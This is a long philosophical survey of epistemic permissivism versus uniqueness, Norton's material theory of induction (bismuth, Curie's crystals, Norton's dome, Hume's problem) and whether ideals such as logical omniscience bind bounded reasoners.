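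If a pill changed Ruth's belief but not her standards, she would risk having a belief that is probably less accurate by those standards. If it also changed her standards, she would be content afterwards, but she doesn't trust the new standards now, so she has no reason to want them.

On the accuracy measure from the previous section, Ruth expects her own degree of belief, 0.91, to have a squared error of 0.08. If a pill gave her either 0.91 or 0.34 at random, she would expect an error of 0.24. Tom expects an error of 0.23 from his own belief and 0.39 from the pill. Both should refuse the pill because each expects it to make their belief less accurate.

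Schoenfield concedes that the pill and the evidence might look equally good from a neutral standpoint, but she denies that anyone reasons from such a standpoint. Ruth can't justify her standards without relying on them, and neither can someone who believes in uniqueness and thinks her own standards are the only rational ones. Schoenfield argues that if we had to justify our most basic ways of reasoning independently, we would all end up as sceptics.

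White thinks the appeal to standards only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. He imagines a student who has all the evidence on some question but doesn't know what to make of it. If she goes to graduate school at MIT, she will acquire standards by which the evidence supports one answer, and if she goes to Berkeley, standards by which it supports the opposite answer. Knowing this, she can hardly see graduate school as a way to find out the truth, and might as well choose a school by its weather. White argues that she is no better off once she has graduated and trusts whichever standards she picked up.

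Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, also finds Schoenfield's reply incomplete. Tom's standards are less accurate when judged by Ruth's. We normally criticise people for reasoning in ways that we think lead to error, so it is odd for Ruth to call his standards fully rational. She would also need to explain how inaccurate standards can be before they stop being permissible. Simpson admits this objection isn't decisive. Ruth could say that Tom isn't to blame for falling short, as Christensen says of people who miss the ideal. But she would then be conceding that Tom isn't ideally rational, which is all Ross's version of uniqueness requires.

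Simpson illustrates the problem with a bet. Suppose someone believes a claim to degree 0.6 but thinks it would be equally rational to believe it to degree 0.2. She can pay $1 for a bet that returns $2 if the claim is true. Given her own belief, the expected gain is 20 cents, but given the other, the expected loss is 60 cents. If she thinks both beliefs are equally rational, the natural advice to act on her own needs a better justification than that it is hers.

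### Whether permissible methods can be reliable

Titelbaum and Kopec think philosophers on both sides have accepted a bad inference. If at least one rational method leads to belief in guilt and at least one to belief in innocence, it doesn't follow that a method picked at random has a 50% chance of being right. A bin with at least one red jellybean and one green one might be almost entirely red.

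They illustrate this with a case they call the Reasoning Room. Ten people have the same evidence but reason about it in different ways. For each hypothesis they consider, nine reach one conclusion and the tenth reaches the opposite. The nine are always right, but nobody can predict who will be the odd one out, and everyone takes that role 10% of the time. If you are in the room, your own reasoning gives you a 90% chance of a true belief, while a random pill gives you 50%. You also know that someone in the room disagrees with you, and Titelbaum and Kopec think you may rationally keep your belief anyway. (Discovering that a particular person disagrees is new evidence, and can call for a change.)

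This answers White's claim that a permissible method can be no more reliable than a coin flip, but it doesn't fully answer his worry about the disputed cases. When two people reach opposite conclusions, exactly one of them is right, so their success rates in those cases add up to 100%. You and any one colleague in the room disagree about a fifth of the hypotheses, and each of you is right on half of those. Your 90% success rate comes mostly from the hypotheses on which you agree.

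A defender of uniqueness can explain the room example another way. Once you reach a conclusion, you have evidence that the others lack, namely that someone with your record of success reached it. Your colleague has different evidence, about a different reasoner. If so, the two of you don't disagree on the same total evidence, and the case isn't permissive. Titelbaum and Kopec discuss this reading, but they mainly aim to show that permissivism doesn't have the consequences White claims, and the example can help show that without proving permissivism true.

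White might reply that the odds favour uniqueness because most evidence points to the truth, while standards acquired by luck need not. He isn't troubled that luck also affects what evidence people have. He once learned that Hume was born in 1711 by opening a random book, and saw nothing wrong with believing it. Titelbaum and Kopec answer that any argument that most evidence isn't misleading should also show that most rational methods aren't. They also doubt that most evidence points to the truth, since for most of history people's evidence about the smallest bits of matter was hugely misleading.

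They add that some arguments for uniqueness assume what they should prove. For example, Feldman says that people who discover other starting points need a reason to prefer their own. If only evidence can count as a reason, this demand presupposes that only evidence may affect rational belief, which is close to uniqueness itself. Ross makes a similar complaint about permissivists, who assume that several different standards can all be ideally rational, which nobody who accepts uniqueness will grant. Both complaints seem fair.

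### Standards that fit a person's abilities

Simpson looks for a reason to keep one's own standards that doesn't imply that everyone else's are worse. He proposes that how well a set of standards works depends on the abilities of the person using it, much as how well software runs depends on the hardware.

His example uses two fictional detectives, Veronica Mars and Nancy Drew, who review the same evidence about two suspects, X and Y. Mars is 70% confident that X is the culprit, and Drew is 70% confident that Y is. Mars is excellent at spotting insincere testimony, so she weighs each statement separately. Drew is poor at this but very good at judging what a large and varied body of evidence supports, so she assesses all the testimony together. Both have long records of success with these methods. Mars has good reason to use her method because it is the most reliable one for her, and she can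 accept that Drew's is the most reliable one for Drew.

This is a better reason than "it's mine", but it justifies fewer disagreements, because the two people must differ in ability and each needs some reason to think that her standards suit her. Simpson also accepts that if the detectives learned enough about each other's methods and records, they might have to move towards a shared view. A defender of uniqueness can question whether the detectives had the same evidence. If Mars notices a hesitation in a witness's voice that Drew misses, Mars has evidence that Drew lacks.

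The proposal is even less helpful for ideal agents. Mars and Drew need different methods because each is good at a task the other is bad at. An ideal agent is good at both tasks, so it has no such reason to prefer one method to another. Simpson may therefore be right about human detectives even if uniqueness is true of ideal agents.

### Practical stakes and recent arguments

Some philosophers allow practical considerations to affect what it is rational to believe. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued in 2002 that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Suppose a juror and a newspaper reader have the same evidence and both think it 80% likely that the defendant is guilty. The juror could send an innocent man to prison, so she might need to be 90% sure before believing him guilty. The reader has less at stake and might need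 only 70%, so he may believe it while the juror should suspend judgment.

The appeal to stakes avoids White's charge of arbitrariness, because stakes raise or lower the threshold for belief in a regular way, unlike a coin toss or a pill. But it supports permissivism only about full belief. The juror and the reader have the same degree of belief, so uniqueness about degrees could still be true. The appeal to stakes also doesn't explain how Ruth and Tom could both be rational, since they sit on the same jury and face the same stakes.

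Recent work has also questioned whether permissivists can let different people rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence without letting one person choose between those conclusions. Schoenfield and Simpson both defend permissivism between people, and their answers to White depend on each person having standards that favour one conclusion. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) argues that the reasons for accepting permissivism between people also support it within one person. One of its arguments turns a reasonable disagreement between peers into a case about a single person.

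Its other argument adapts a puzzle about choice to the virtues of theories, such as simplicity. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music. If she valued the two exactly equally, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. The careers seem to be good in ways she can't measure on one scale. The paper argues that theoretical virtues can be just as hard to compare for one person as they are between two people.

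If one person's standards can permit either verdict, permissivism covers more cases but loses its best answer to the pill argument. Ruth can refuse the pill because her standards favour guilt. A juror whose standards permit both verdicts has no such reason, so White can again ask why she should study the evidence instead of taking the pill.

### What a universal standard could require

If uniqueness is true, a universal standard would lead everyone with the same evidence to the same conclusion. If Ruth and Tom really do have the same total evidence, then at least one of them should change their mind without hearing anything new. To work out which, we would need to know the correct prior, which Caticha's rules don't supply.

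If permissivism is true, the same rules could still bind everyone, but people would share only the limits on what they may believe. Given her prior, Ruth would have to end at 0.91 and could not simply adopt Tom's 0.34. Both would have to accept whatever their evidence logically guarantees. A stricter permissivist could also rule out some priors as unreasonable, and an advocate of moderate uniqueness would forbid Ruth and Tom to believe opposite verdicts. But the confused person Caticha wanted to help could learn from permissive rules which beliefs are allowed and still not know which one to hold.

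## The view that good inductive rules hold only locally

An inductive inference is one whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues under the slogan "All induction is local" that facts about a particular subject justify the inductive inferences people make about it, and that no rule does this for all subjects. Permissivists and their opponents disagree about how many conclusions the rules of inference allow, but they mostly assume that the same rules apply to every subject.

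Norton writes mainly about how strongly evidence supports a claim, and only occasionally about degrees of belief, but in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) he extends the point to both. He holds that nobody should presume that credences ought to be probabilities without a positive reason that applies to the case at hand. He therefore rejects both the subjectivists' general demand for coherence and Caticha's universal rules.

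### Bismuth and wax

Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both arguments have the form of enumerative induction, which infers that all As are B from the fact that some As are B. Yet chemists rely on the first after measuring a few samples, and nobody should rely on the second.

Norton explains that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. The fact about elements justifies the first inference, and no similar fact justifies the second. A few elements, such as sulfur, have several forms with different melting points, so the chemist's conclusion is very likely but not certain.

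A defender of universal rules might add a condition, such as that the As must be uniform in the relevant way. Norton replies that unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax, we can only explain "uniform" as meaning that the inference works. Requiring A and B to be natural kinds doesn't help either, since scientists learn which kinds are natural from their theories of the subject.

In deductive logic, by contrast, "All As are B, so some As are B" is a good argument whatever A and B are, provided there are some As. Norton thinks this success misled philosophers into looking for inductive rules of the same sort. McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, agrees that looking for such rules was a mistake but disputes Norton's history, since writers as early as Aristotle and Cicero had treated induction without formal rules.

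### Marie Curie's crystals

Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride. In her doctoral dissertation of 1903, she reported that its crystals looked exactly like those of barium chloride. Although hardly any radium chloride existed to check, she stated this as a fact about the compound in general, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford repeated it in a survey ten years later.

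Curie's samples of radium chloride were all in Paris, but she didn't conclude that all radium chloride is there. Nor could she have generalised from just any feature of the crystals' shape. Common salt, for example, usually forms cubes, but it forms octahedra if urea is present. Crystallographers had needed more than a century to find a description that carries over from one sample to the next. They sort crystals into seven systems according to the axes of their structure, and cubes and octahedra belong to the same system.

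The background fact here is Haüy's principle, named after the crystallographer René Just Haüy. It states that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystallographic form. Anyone who knows this can infer the form of all radium chloride from a speck, with a small risk that it is an exception that crystallises in more than one way. Chemists also knew that chemically similar substances tend to form similar crystals, which made the match with barium chloride more credible.

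Norton considers whether Bayes' rule could justify Curie's confidence instead. Let *H* be the claim that all radium chloride belongs to one particular crystal system, and let *q* be the probability that a given sample would belong to it even if *H* were false. If the samples are independent, *n* matching samples multiply the odds of *H* by 1/*qⁿ*. Starting from even odds, three matching samples raise the probability of *H* to 99.9% if *q* is 0.1, but only to 58% if *q* is 0.9. The result therefore depends heavily on *q*, and we need knowledge of crystals to set its value. We also have to choose the right description of the crystals before calculating, and Norton considers this choice the most important part of the reasoning.

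### Why Norton expects no universal rule

Norton argues that every general scheme of induction proposed so far fails somewhere. Enumerative induction fails for wax. The popular idea that evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it is far too permissive. Norton (2014) points out in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* that if Copernicus's astronomy entails the observed motions of the planets, so does his astronomy combined with his mystical claims about the sun.

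Some philosophers therefore require the hypothesis to be the best explanation of the evidence. In 1897 the physicist J. J. Thomson found that electric and magnetic fields deflected cathode rays as if the rays were streams of charged particles, and he concluded that they were. Thirty years later, Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer found that the same rays scattered off a nickel crystal like waves. Norton thinks the inferences to particles and to waves were both strong because of what physicists knew about particles and waves. Calling each hypothesis "the best explanation" doesn't show how strong the inference was, and philosophers don't agree on what an explanation is.

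This survey of past failures can't prove that no universal scheme will ever succeed. That conclusion would be an induction, and by Norton's own theory an induction needs a fact to justify it.

He next argues that local facts explain why good inferences succeed. For example, the number after 1, 3, 5, 7 could be 9, if these are the odd numbers, or 11, if they are 1 followed by the odd primes. We can't tell which without knowing where the numbers came from. But Galileo found that a falling body covers distances in these ratios in successive equal intervals of time. His units of time were arbitrary, so he had reason to think the ratios would be the same for any unit.

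This fact rules out the primes. If we double the unit of time, we have to add the distances in pairs. The odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 become 4, 12 and 20, which are still in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5, but the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 becomes 4, 12 and 24, which are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6. Norton reports that the only laws that pass this test make the total distance proportional to some power *p* of the time. The distance covered in the second interval is then 2ᵖ − 1 times the distance in the first. Since Galileo measured a ratio of 3, *p* must be 2, and the rest of the sequence follows. Galileo couldn't have proved this, but it shows how a fact about falling bodies can support an inference that others might base on a general preference for simple laws.

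Norton's most general argument, which doesn't depend on examples, is that for any inductive inference we can describe a world in which it would fail, because its conclusion always excludes some possibilities that the premises allow. The inference is therefore appropriate only where the facts are favourable. John Stuart Mill proposed one fact that would support all inductions, the uniformity of nature. But nature is uniform in some respects and not in others, and once we specify which, we are relying on particular facts about particular subjects.

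This argument works well against rules meant to deliver true conclusions, but it is weaker against conditionalization, which is meant to deliver only a correct response to the evidence. Norton answers that even a Bayesian makes an assumption about the subject, namely that probabilities are the right way to represent support for claims about it. To show that this assumption can be false, he needs a case where probabilities misrepresent that support.

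### A physical system without probabilities

Norton (2010) describes such a case in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*. A small mass sits motionless at the top of a frictionless dome. For a dome of a certain shape, Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, undisturbed. The equations determine which futures are possible but give no probabilities for them. How strongly does this information support the claim that the mass will move within the next second?

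Compare a radioactive atom. Physics gives the probability that it will decay within a time *T* as

P(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*T*/τ)

where τ is a constant that differs between elements. An ideal agent who knows τ should adopt this probability as its degree of belief. The formula has no memory, which means that an atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next second than a new one. The mass on the dome has no memory either, so this formula seems the natural one to use. But if τ is 0.1 seconds, the probability of movement within a second is over 99.99%. If τ is 1 second it is 63%, and if τ is 10 seconds it is about 10%. Nothing in the physics of the dome favours any of these values, so anyone who chooses one has added a physical property that the dome doesn't have.

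Spreading belief evenly over all future times doesn't solve the problem. The probabilities would no longer add up to 1, and movement between the second and fourth seconds would be exactly twice as probable as movement between the first and second, a comparison the physics doesn't support. Norton concludes that a Bayesian can't analyse the dome responsibly. He proposes a logic with only three values (*necessary*, *possible* and *impossible*) and says that movement in any future interval is simply possible.

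Norton's logic gives the same value to the claim that the mass moves within 10 seconds and the claim that it moves within 100 seconds, although the first implies the second and not the reverse. Van Horn's theorem requires the second claim to be strictly more plausible, so Norton has to reject that requirement, which many people would find harder to give up than a precise value for τ.

A subjective Bayesian could choose a value for τ and call it an opinion. Norton replies that this changes the question from what the evidence supports to what someone happens to think. He adds that evidence won't correct the opinion here. Suppose one observer chooses 1 second and another chooses 10 seconds. However long they watch the motionless mass, the first observer will assign a 63% probability to movement in the next second, and the other about 10%. These are good objections to treating the numbers as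 measures of evidential support. But subjectivists claim only that a rational agent's opinions must be coherent, and both observers' opinions are.

Richard Dawid has adapted the dome into an objection to Norton. In his version, some inductions seem reasonable although no local fact appears to justify them. Peden (2021) defends Norton's theory against this objection in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*

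### Hume's problem of induction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked why we should expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. We can't prove by deduction that they will, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun won't rise tomorrow. If we argue from the past success of such expectations, we are using induction to justify induction. We could justify each inductive rule by a different one, but that rule would need another, and so on without end.

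Norton thinks this problem arises only if induction depends on general rules. In his theory, we have to justify only facts, not a rule. For example, we believe that samples of an element are alike because we know they consist of atoms of the same type arranged in the same way. We know this from other work in chemistry and physics, which relied on further facts. The chain of reasons may be long, but following it is a normal part of science.

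But scientists learned those facts by induction too. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, asks how the process could have started. Before anyone knew anything by induction, people would have had only their observations and what they could deduce from them. According to Norton, their first induction would have needed a background fact, but every such fact he mentions is a generalisation that people could only have learned by induction. So they would have needed inductive knowledge before they could get any.

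Norton could avoid this by saying that the fact only has to be true, whether or not anyone knows it. In 2003 he says that such facts justify an inference even if the scientist is unaware of them, but he also says that to learn a fact by induction we must already know one. Kelly points out that if truth were enough, Hume's problem would be easy for everybody. A defender of universal rules could equally say that induction is justified because the world happens to suit it. Requiring only truth would also be little help as a standard of rational belief, since an agent can't use a fact it has no reason to believe.

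In *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* (2009), Norton replies to an earlier version of Kelly's objection and a similar one by the philosopher John Worrall. He doubts there was ever a first induction. Our distant ancestors probably didn't separate inference from hunches and hearsay, and evolution may have given them some general beliefs, such as that heights are dangerous. He also doubts that anyone could describe an observation without general knowledge, because even to understand "the ball is red", a person must know something about balls and colours. Kelly answers that recognising red things may be just an ability, which doesn't require knowing that any generalisation is true.

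Norton's main reply is that scientific claims help to support one another, like the stones of an arch, rather than being built up in layers from observation. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravity to justify fitting an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus, and Newton had shown how to infer the law from the fact that planets return along the same paths. Just as builders hold up an unfinished arch with scaffolding, scientists rely on conjectures until they have enough evidence to replace them.

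This explains how a mature science can be well supported even though nobody could have built it one secure step at a time. But if facts can support each other in this way, it is unclear why rules can't. Norton answers that scientists do support facts with other facts, whereas nobody carries out inductions on inductions on inductions. That is a fair point about scientific practice, but it doesn't provide the justification Hume asked for, because a common practice may still be unjustified.

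There might also be more than one self-supporting system of beliefs. A conspiracy theorist can treat the lack of evidence for a government plot as proof of a good cover-up, and the theorist's other beliefs will support this reasoning. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton says that two equally well-supported sciences that contradicted each other would lead to "inductive anarchy", because each would justify its own logic. He expects rivals to drop out as systems of belief grow and have to account for more of the world. This is plausible for conspiracy theories, but it is a general claim about how evidence works and doesn't seem to be local.

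Norton later called his 2003 answer to Hume "too hasty", though he still thought its basic idea was sound. Kelly thinks the material theory is no better placed than its rivals to answer Hume, but he finds it attractive in other ways and doesn't think a good theory of induction has to answer Hume.

### General principles behind local inferences

In *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, Worrall (2010) argues that Norton's local inferences must involve general principles to be convincing, and that these principles need support of their own. He thinks the right response is a sophisticated version of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists propose a theory, deduce predictions from it and test them. On this approach, "all samples of an element melt at the same temperature" is a premise. Together with the measured melting point of one bismuth sample, it entails the melting point of all bismuth,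 so no inductive step is left to explain.

Norton accepts that background facts can sometimes turn an induction into a deduction, as they nearly do in Galileo's case. He and Worrall disagree about what supports the general premise. Worrall wants general rules for testing it, and Norton would ask how those rules avoid also supporting Copernicus's claims about the sun. Worrall's criticism doesn't refute Norton's point that knowledge of elements makes the difference between inductions about bismuth and wax. But it does weaken Norton's claim to have dissolved Hume's problem, since the general premise still needs a justification.

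Bayesians can accept the same examples by putting the local facts into the prior. Suppose a chemist in Curie's time is 95% sure that radium chloride always crystallises in one system but has no idea which of the seven. The chemist's credence that it is always the monoclinic system, to which barium chloride belongs, is then about 14%. One monoclinic sample raises this to 95%, assuming that such a sample is equally likely whether the substance has one form or several. Someone who believes that wax is a mixture would use the same rule with a different prior and learn much less from one sample.

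Norton calls this kind of analysis superfluous, because the chemist's background knowledge already settles the matter and the numbers only seem to add precision. But a superfluous rule can still be true, and if conditionalization gives the right answer for both bismuth and wax, the contrast between them is no evidence against it. The calculation can also be useful when the chemist is less sure of the background fact. At 50% confidence in a single system, one sample would raise the credence only to 50%.

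Norton can still claim that the rule alone doesn't tell us what to infer. In *No Place to Stand*, a chapter of his book, he argues that no calculus of induction can be complete, and that this is why Bayesians have never solved the problem of choosing priors. Many Bayesians would agree that the prior has to come from outside the calculus. They could then keep one rule for all subjects and let the facts determine what it recommends. The dome is Norton's best argument against this compromise, because in that case he denies that the facts support any prior at all.

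### Is "follow the local facts" a universal rule?

Norton tells everyone, on every subject, to infer only what the local facts support. This is a universal rule but a very thin one, like the advice to drive on whichever side of the road the local law requires. That advice applies everywhere, but nobody can learn from it which side to use. Norton can accept a universal rule of this kind and still deny that there is a universal method for getting from evidence to conclusions.

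A more serious difficulty is explaining how a fact supports an inference. Elements are generally uniform and bismuth is an element, so bismuth is probably uniform. Diseases of a certain type are generally mild and this patient has one, so this patient's illness is probably mild. Both arguments go from what is generally true to what is probably true in one case, which looks like a rule that applies to any subject. Norton could reply that each step needs another fact, such as that the patient is not unusually frail. But then we can ask what connects that fact to the conclusion, and it is hard to see how the answer could always be another fact.

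In a similar example, Kelly trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because he knows it is more reliable. The norm of trusting the *Journal* more depends on facts about the two newspapers, but a traditional philosopher would say that it follows from a much more general norm about evidence. Everyone agrees that some induction is local. The dispute is about whether induction is "local all the way down" or whether general norms underlie the local ones.

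Norton's view is hardest to defend in the cases Caticha cares about most, where people know very little. It implies that someone with no relevant background facts should draw no inductive conclusion, just as we shouldn't guess what follows 1, 3, 5, 7. But Kelly cites Marc Lange, who found many cases in the history of astronomy and ecology where scientists had almost no theory and still rightly expected the patterns they saw to continue. Norton could reply that even these scientists knew something relevant, such as that earlier patterns in the sky had lasted. But the less they knew about their particular subject, the more their inferences must have depended on very general facts, and the harder it is to call those inferences local.

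## Whether an unreachable ideal can bind limited reasoners

Whether the rules of inference are universal or local, it seems pointless to hold people to rules they can't follow. Coherence looks like one. Every logical truth has a probability of 1, so a coherent agent must be certain of all of them. It must also give equal credence to any two logically equivalent claims, and be at least as sure of a claim's consequences as of the claim itself. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no finite reasoner has it.

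Mathematicians know how to calculate the digit of pi whose position is a 1 followed by a million zeros, but their methods would take far longer than the universe has existed. A sensible person would give each of the ten possible values a credence of about 10%. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so if it is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible case, and a coherent agent must be as sure of this as that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about an earlier digit. The person at 10% is therefore incoherent, although nobody could tell them which of the ten credences to raise.

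This is a truth of arithmetic, and some logicians would not count it as a truth of logic. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) defends the requirement to be certain of logical truths, and thinks the reasons for it extend to arithmetic and other subjects that people can settle by thought alone.

Even simple logic can exceed what a finite mind can do. Suppose an engineer has opinions on 100 yes-or-no claims and wants to check that they are consistent by going through every combination of true and false. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Shortcuts often help with such problems. But for richer logics, which include "all" and "some", no algorithm can determine in every case whether a statement is a logical truth.

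### The argument from "ought implies can"

The most common objection to the claim that rationality requires logical omniscience has three premises: if rationality requires it, then people ought to be logically omniscient; if they ought to be, then they can be; and they can't be. The objector concludes that rationality doesn't require it.

Smithies replies that "ought" has two senses here. In a thick sense, people ought to do what others can fairly blame them for not doing, which depends on their abilities. In a thin sense, people ought to do whatever a standard requires, even if they can't. Nobody ought to be logically omniscient in the thick sense, so the first premise is false. In the thin sense, people ought to be, but it doesn't follow that they can be, so the second premise is false.

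The thin sense is familiar from other cases. People with Capgras delusion believe an impostor has replaced their spouse. They may be unable to stop believing it, but the belief is still irrational. Richard Feldman writes, "It is our plight to be believers. We ought to do it right." He compares believers to chefs, who ought to cook delicious food whether or not they can.

An objector can answer that other people avoid the delusion and other chefs cook well, whereas nobody is logically omniscient. Smithies asks why the limits of a whole species should matter when the limits of one person don't. His question shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that a standard nobody could meet is the right one for belief. To show that, defenders of the standard have to explain what is good about logical omniscience.

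Richard Foley doubts that an unreachable ideal can bind limited reasoners. Knowing every fact, like knowing all of logic, is an ideal that people can come closer to or fall further from, yet everyone agrees that a rational agent may be ignorant of facts. Foley sees no reason to treat ignorance of logic differently.

Christensen answers with an example that Smithies retells. Kelly has noticed a grizzly cub nearby and knows that people near bear cubs are in danger, but she never draws the obvious conclusion that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that people near bear cubs are in danger, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. An agent that never made this kind of mistake would be logically omniscient.

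Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, adds that a rule requiring people to believe every truth would defeat itself. Suppose there is a bear nearby and you are unsure whether there is. The rule requires you to believe both of these truths. But once you believe there is a bear, you are no longer unsure, so your belief that you are unsure is false.

These replies show a difference between logic and fact, but they are more convincing about Kelly than about the digit of pi. Kelly missed a single step that anyone could have taken, whereas finding the digit takes a calculation too long for anyone to do. Christensen regards not knowing the digit as the same fault as Kelly's, taken to its limit, but a critic can agree that Kelly was at fault and still deny that it is a fault not to do an impossible calculation.

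### Standards fitted to real minds

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time and information should stop searching once they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak took a similar view of inference. He argued that a rational agent has to draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs but need not draw all of them.

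Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares reasoning with action. Nobody can require you to lift a five-ton boulder. It might also be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when you could take the train, because the walk would waste time and energy. Thorstad thinks that, similarly, some calculations are impossible for us, and others are possible but take more time and effort than they are worth.

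He argues that it is therefore often rational to use heuristics, which are methods that ignore some of the evidence or skip some of the inferences. A heuristic may be almost as accurate as a full analysis and take far less effort, or it may be the only method a person can carry out. Sometimes a heuristic is more accurate, because a complicated method can mistake random quirks in past data for a real pattern. An ideal agent with a suitable prior wouldn't make that mistake, so this last advantage is no argument against the ideal. But it means that more calculation won't always bring a real person closer to the truth.

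How well a heuristic works also depends on where it is used. Simon compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. The engineer with the alarm might save time by ignoring how rare faults are. This would do little harm in a factory where half the machines were faulty, but a great deal of harm in one where 1% were. Thorstad concludes that it makes little sense to call a heuristic rational or irrational without saying where people will use it. An experiment in which a heuristic fails doesn't show that people are wrong to use it elsewhere.

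Simon turned from evaluating beliefs to evaluating the deliberation that produces them, and Thorstad follows him. Suppose an engineer has 30 seconds to decide whether to stop a machine, uses the best quick method available, and ends up with incoherent credences. Thorstad offers two ways to describe the case. On the first, the beliefs are rational because a rational procedure produced them. On the second, the beliefs are irrational, but the engineer could have avoided them only by taking more time than he had. The second description is compatible with everything defenders of the ideal say. Thorstad himself leans toward a stronger view, on which there is only one kind of rationality and it takes our limits into account.

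Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, bases a standard for limited reasoners on reliability. He imagines a mathematical theorem, X, that nobody has discovered and that is extremely hard to prove. A perfect reasoner, SuperMind, would immediately prove and believe it. Hughes can't prove it, so he suspends judgment and thinks he is rational to do so. Similarly, SuperMind might work out from a mass of evidence that the probability of rain in Paris next Wednesday is exactly 0.67745, while Hughes can say only that it is between 0.5 and 0.8. Hughes argues that it is rational to believe something if and only if you can use a reliable method to form a belief about it. He has no such method for the theorem, so he would be guessing.

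This fits the examples well and explains why a lucky guess isn't rational. But he has so far worked it out only for believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment. In the pi example, it implies that we should suspend judgment on whether the digit is a 7. It doesn't explain why 10% would be a better credence than 60%.

### Whether the lower standard is arbitrary

What a person can do depends on what we hold fixed. Hughes can't prove Theorem X with the mathematics he learned at school, but he might be able to after many years of study and with drugs that nobody has invented yet. Anyone who wants a standard that people can meet has to say which of their limitations count.

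Carr thinks there is no principled way to decide which limitations excuse people from meeting the ideal. Defenders of bounded rationality usually excuse people for slow minds and small memories. They don't excuse them for bias, delusion or overrating their own driving skill, although people may find these just as hard to escape.

Carr also argues that ordinary standards are partly a matter of convention. Suppose someone jumps straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's four-square theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). The inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that a community needs a small, shared set of rules so that its members can trust what others tell them. Many sets would do this equally well, so choosing one is a convention, like choosing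 which side of the road to drive on. An ideal agent could use every valid rule and would not have to choose.

Hughes thinks reliability explains such cases better than convention does. Thorstad points out that his own approach does not rely on convention. If one person can think longer and harder than another without sacrificing more, it may be rational for her to do so, whatever rules her neighbours have settled on.

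Thorstad proposes that the limits that count are those of a person's cognitive architecture, cognitive scientists' term for the features of a mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but what someone has in mind at the moment is not. This classifies most of Carr's examples as people usually do. Slow processing is part of the architecture, while overconfidence is an attitude that the same mind could have avoided by reasoning better.

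Under the proposal, Hughes has no excuse for his ignorance of advanced mathematics, because a lack of training isn't architectural. Thorstad could excuse him by adding that the theorem isn't worth years of study to him. That seems right, but it makes the standard depend on what people care about as well as on how their minds work. Two people with the same cognitive architecture and evidence could then have different obligations to think further.

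Carr accepts standards for limited reasoners and thinks they belong to the same scale as the ideal. She illustrates this with a library example. Kerry ought to return her books by 6:00 p.m. But at 5:40 she is an hour away, and given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and apply the same rules, differing only in what they take as given. In the same way, people ought never to forget evidence, but if they do forget some, they ought to have credences that fit what they remember.

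Caticha claims less by comparing the ideal agent with a frictionless plane, since nobody thinks that a real plane ought to have less friction. If coherence is an idealisation of this kind, it may be useful without binding anyone. Carr accepts that ideal agents help philosophers leave out distracting details, but insists that the norms describing these agents are also genuine norms for us. The comparison with physics doesn't support that claim, and the library supports it only if we already accept that its rules apply to us.

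### Moving part of the way

An unreachable ideal could still guide people if getting closer to it were always an improvement. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that reducing incoherence can benefit even those who never eliminate it. For example, the agent who believed to degree 0.6 that a pump would fail, and to degree 0.6 that it wouldn't, faced a sure loss of 20 cents to a bookmaker and a squared error of 0.52 whether or not the pump failed. Both figures fall as she lowers the two credences together toward 0.5. At 0.55 each, the sure loss is 10 cents and the error is 0.505. At 0.5 each, the sure loss disappears and the error is 0.50.

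However, reducing incoherence guarantees better accuracy only when credences change in certain ways. She could also move from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 for failure and 0.2 for no failure. The bookmaker's sure gain again falls to 10 cents, so by that measure she is as close to coherence as she was at 0.55 and 0.55. But if the pump keeps working, her squared error rises to 1.45.

With the digit of pi, people can take only some of these paths. Someone who gives each of the ten values a credence of 12% can see, without knowing the digit, that something is wrong, because the credences add up to 120%. Lowering each one to 10% is certain to be an improvement. Removing the remaining incoherence requires raising the credence in the correct value to 100%, and the person doesn't know which value that is.

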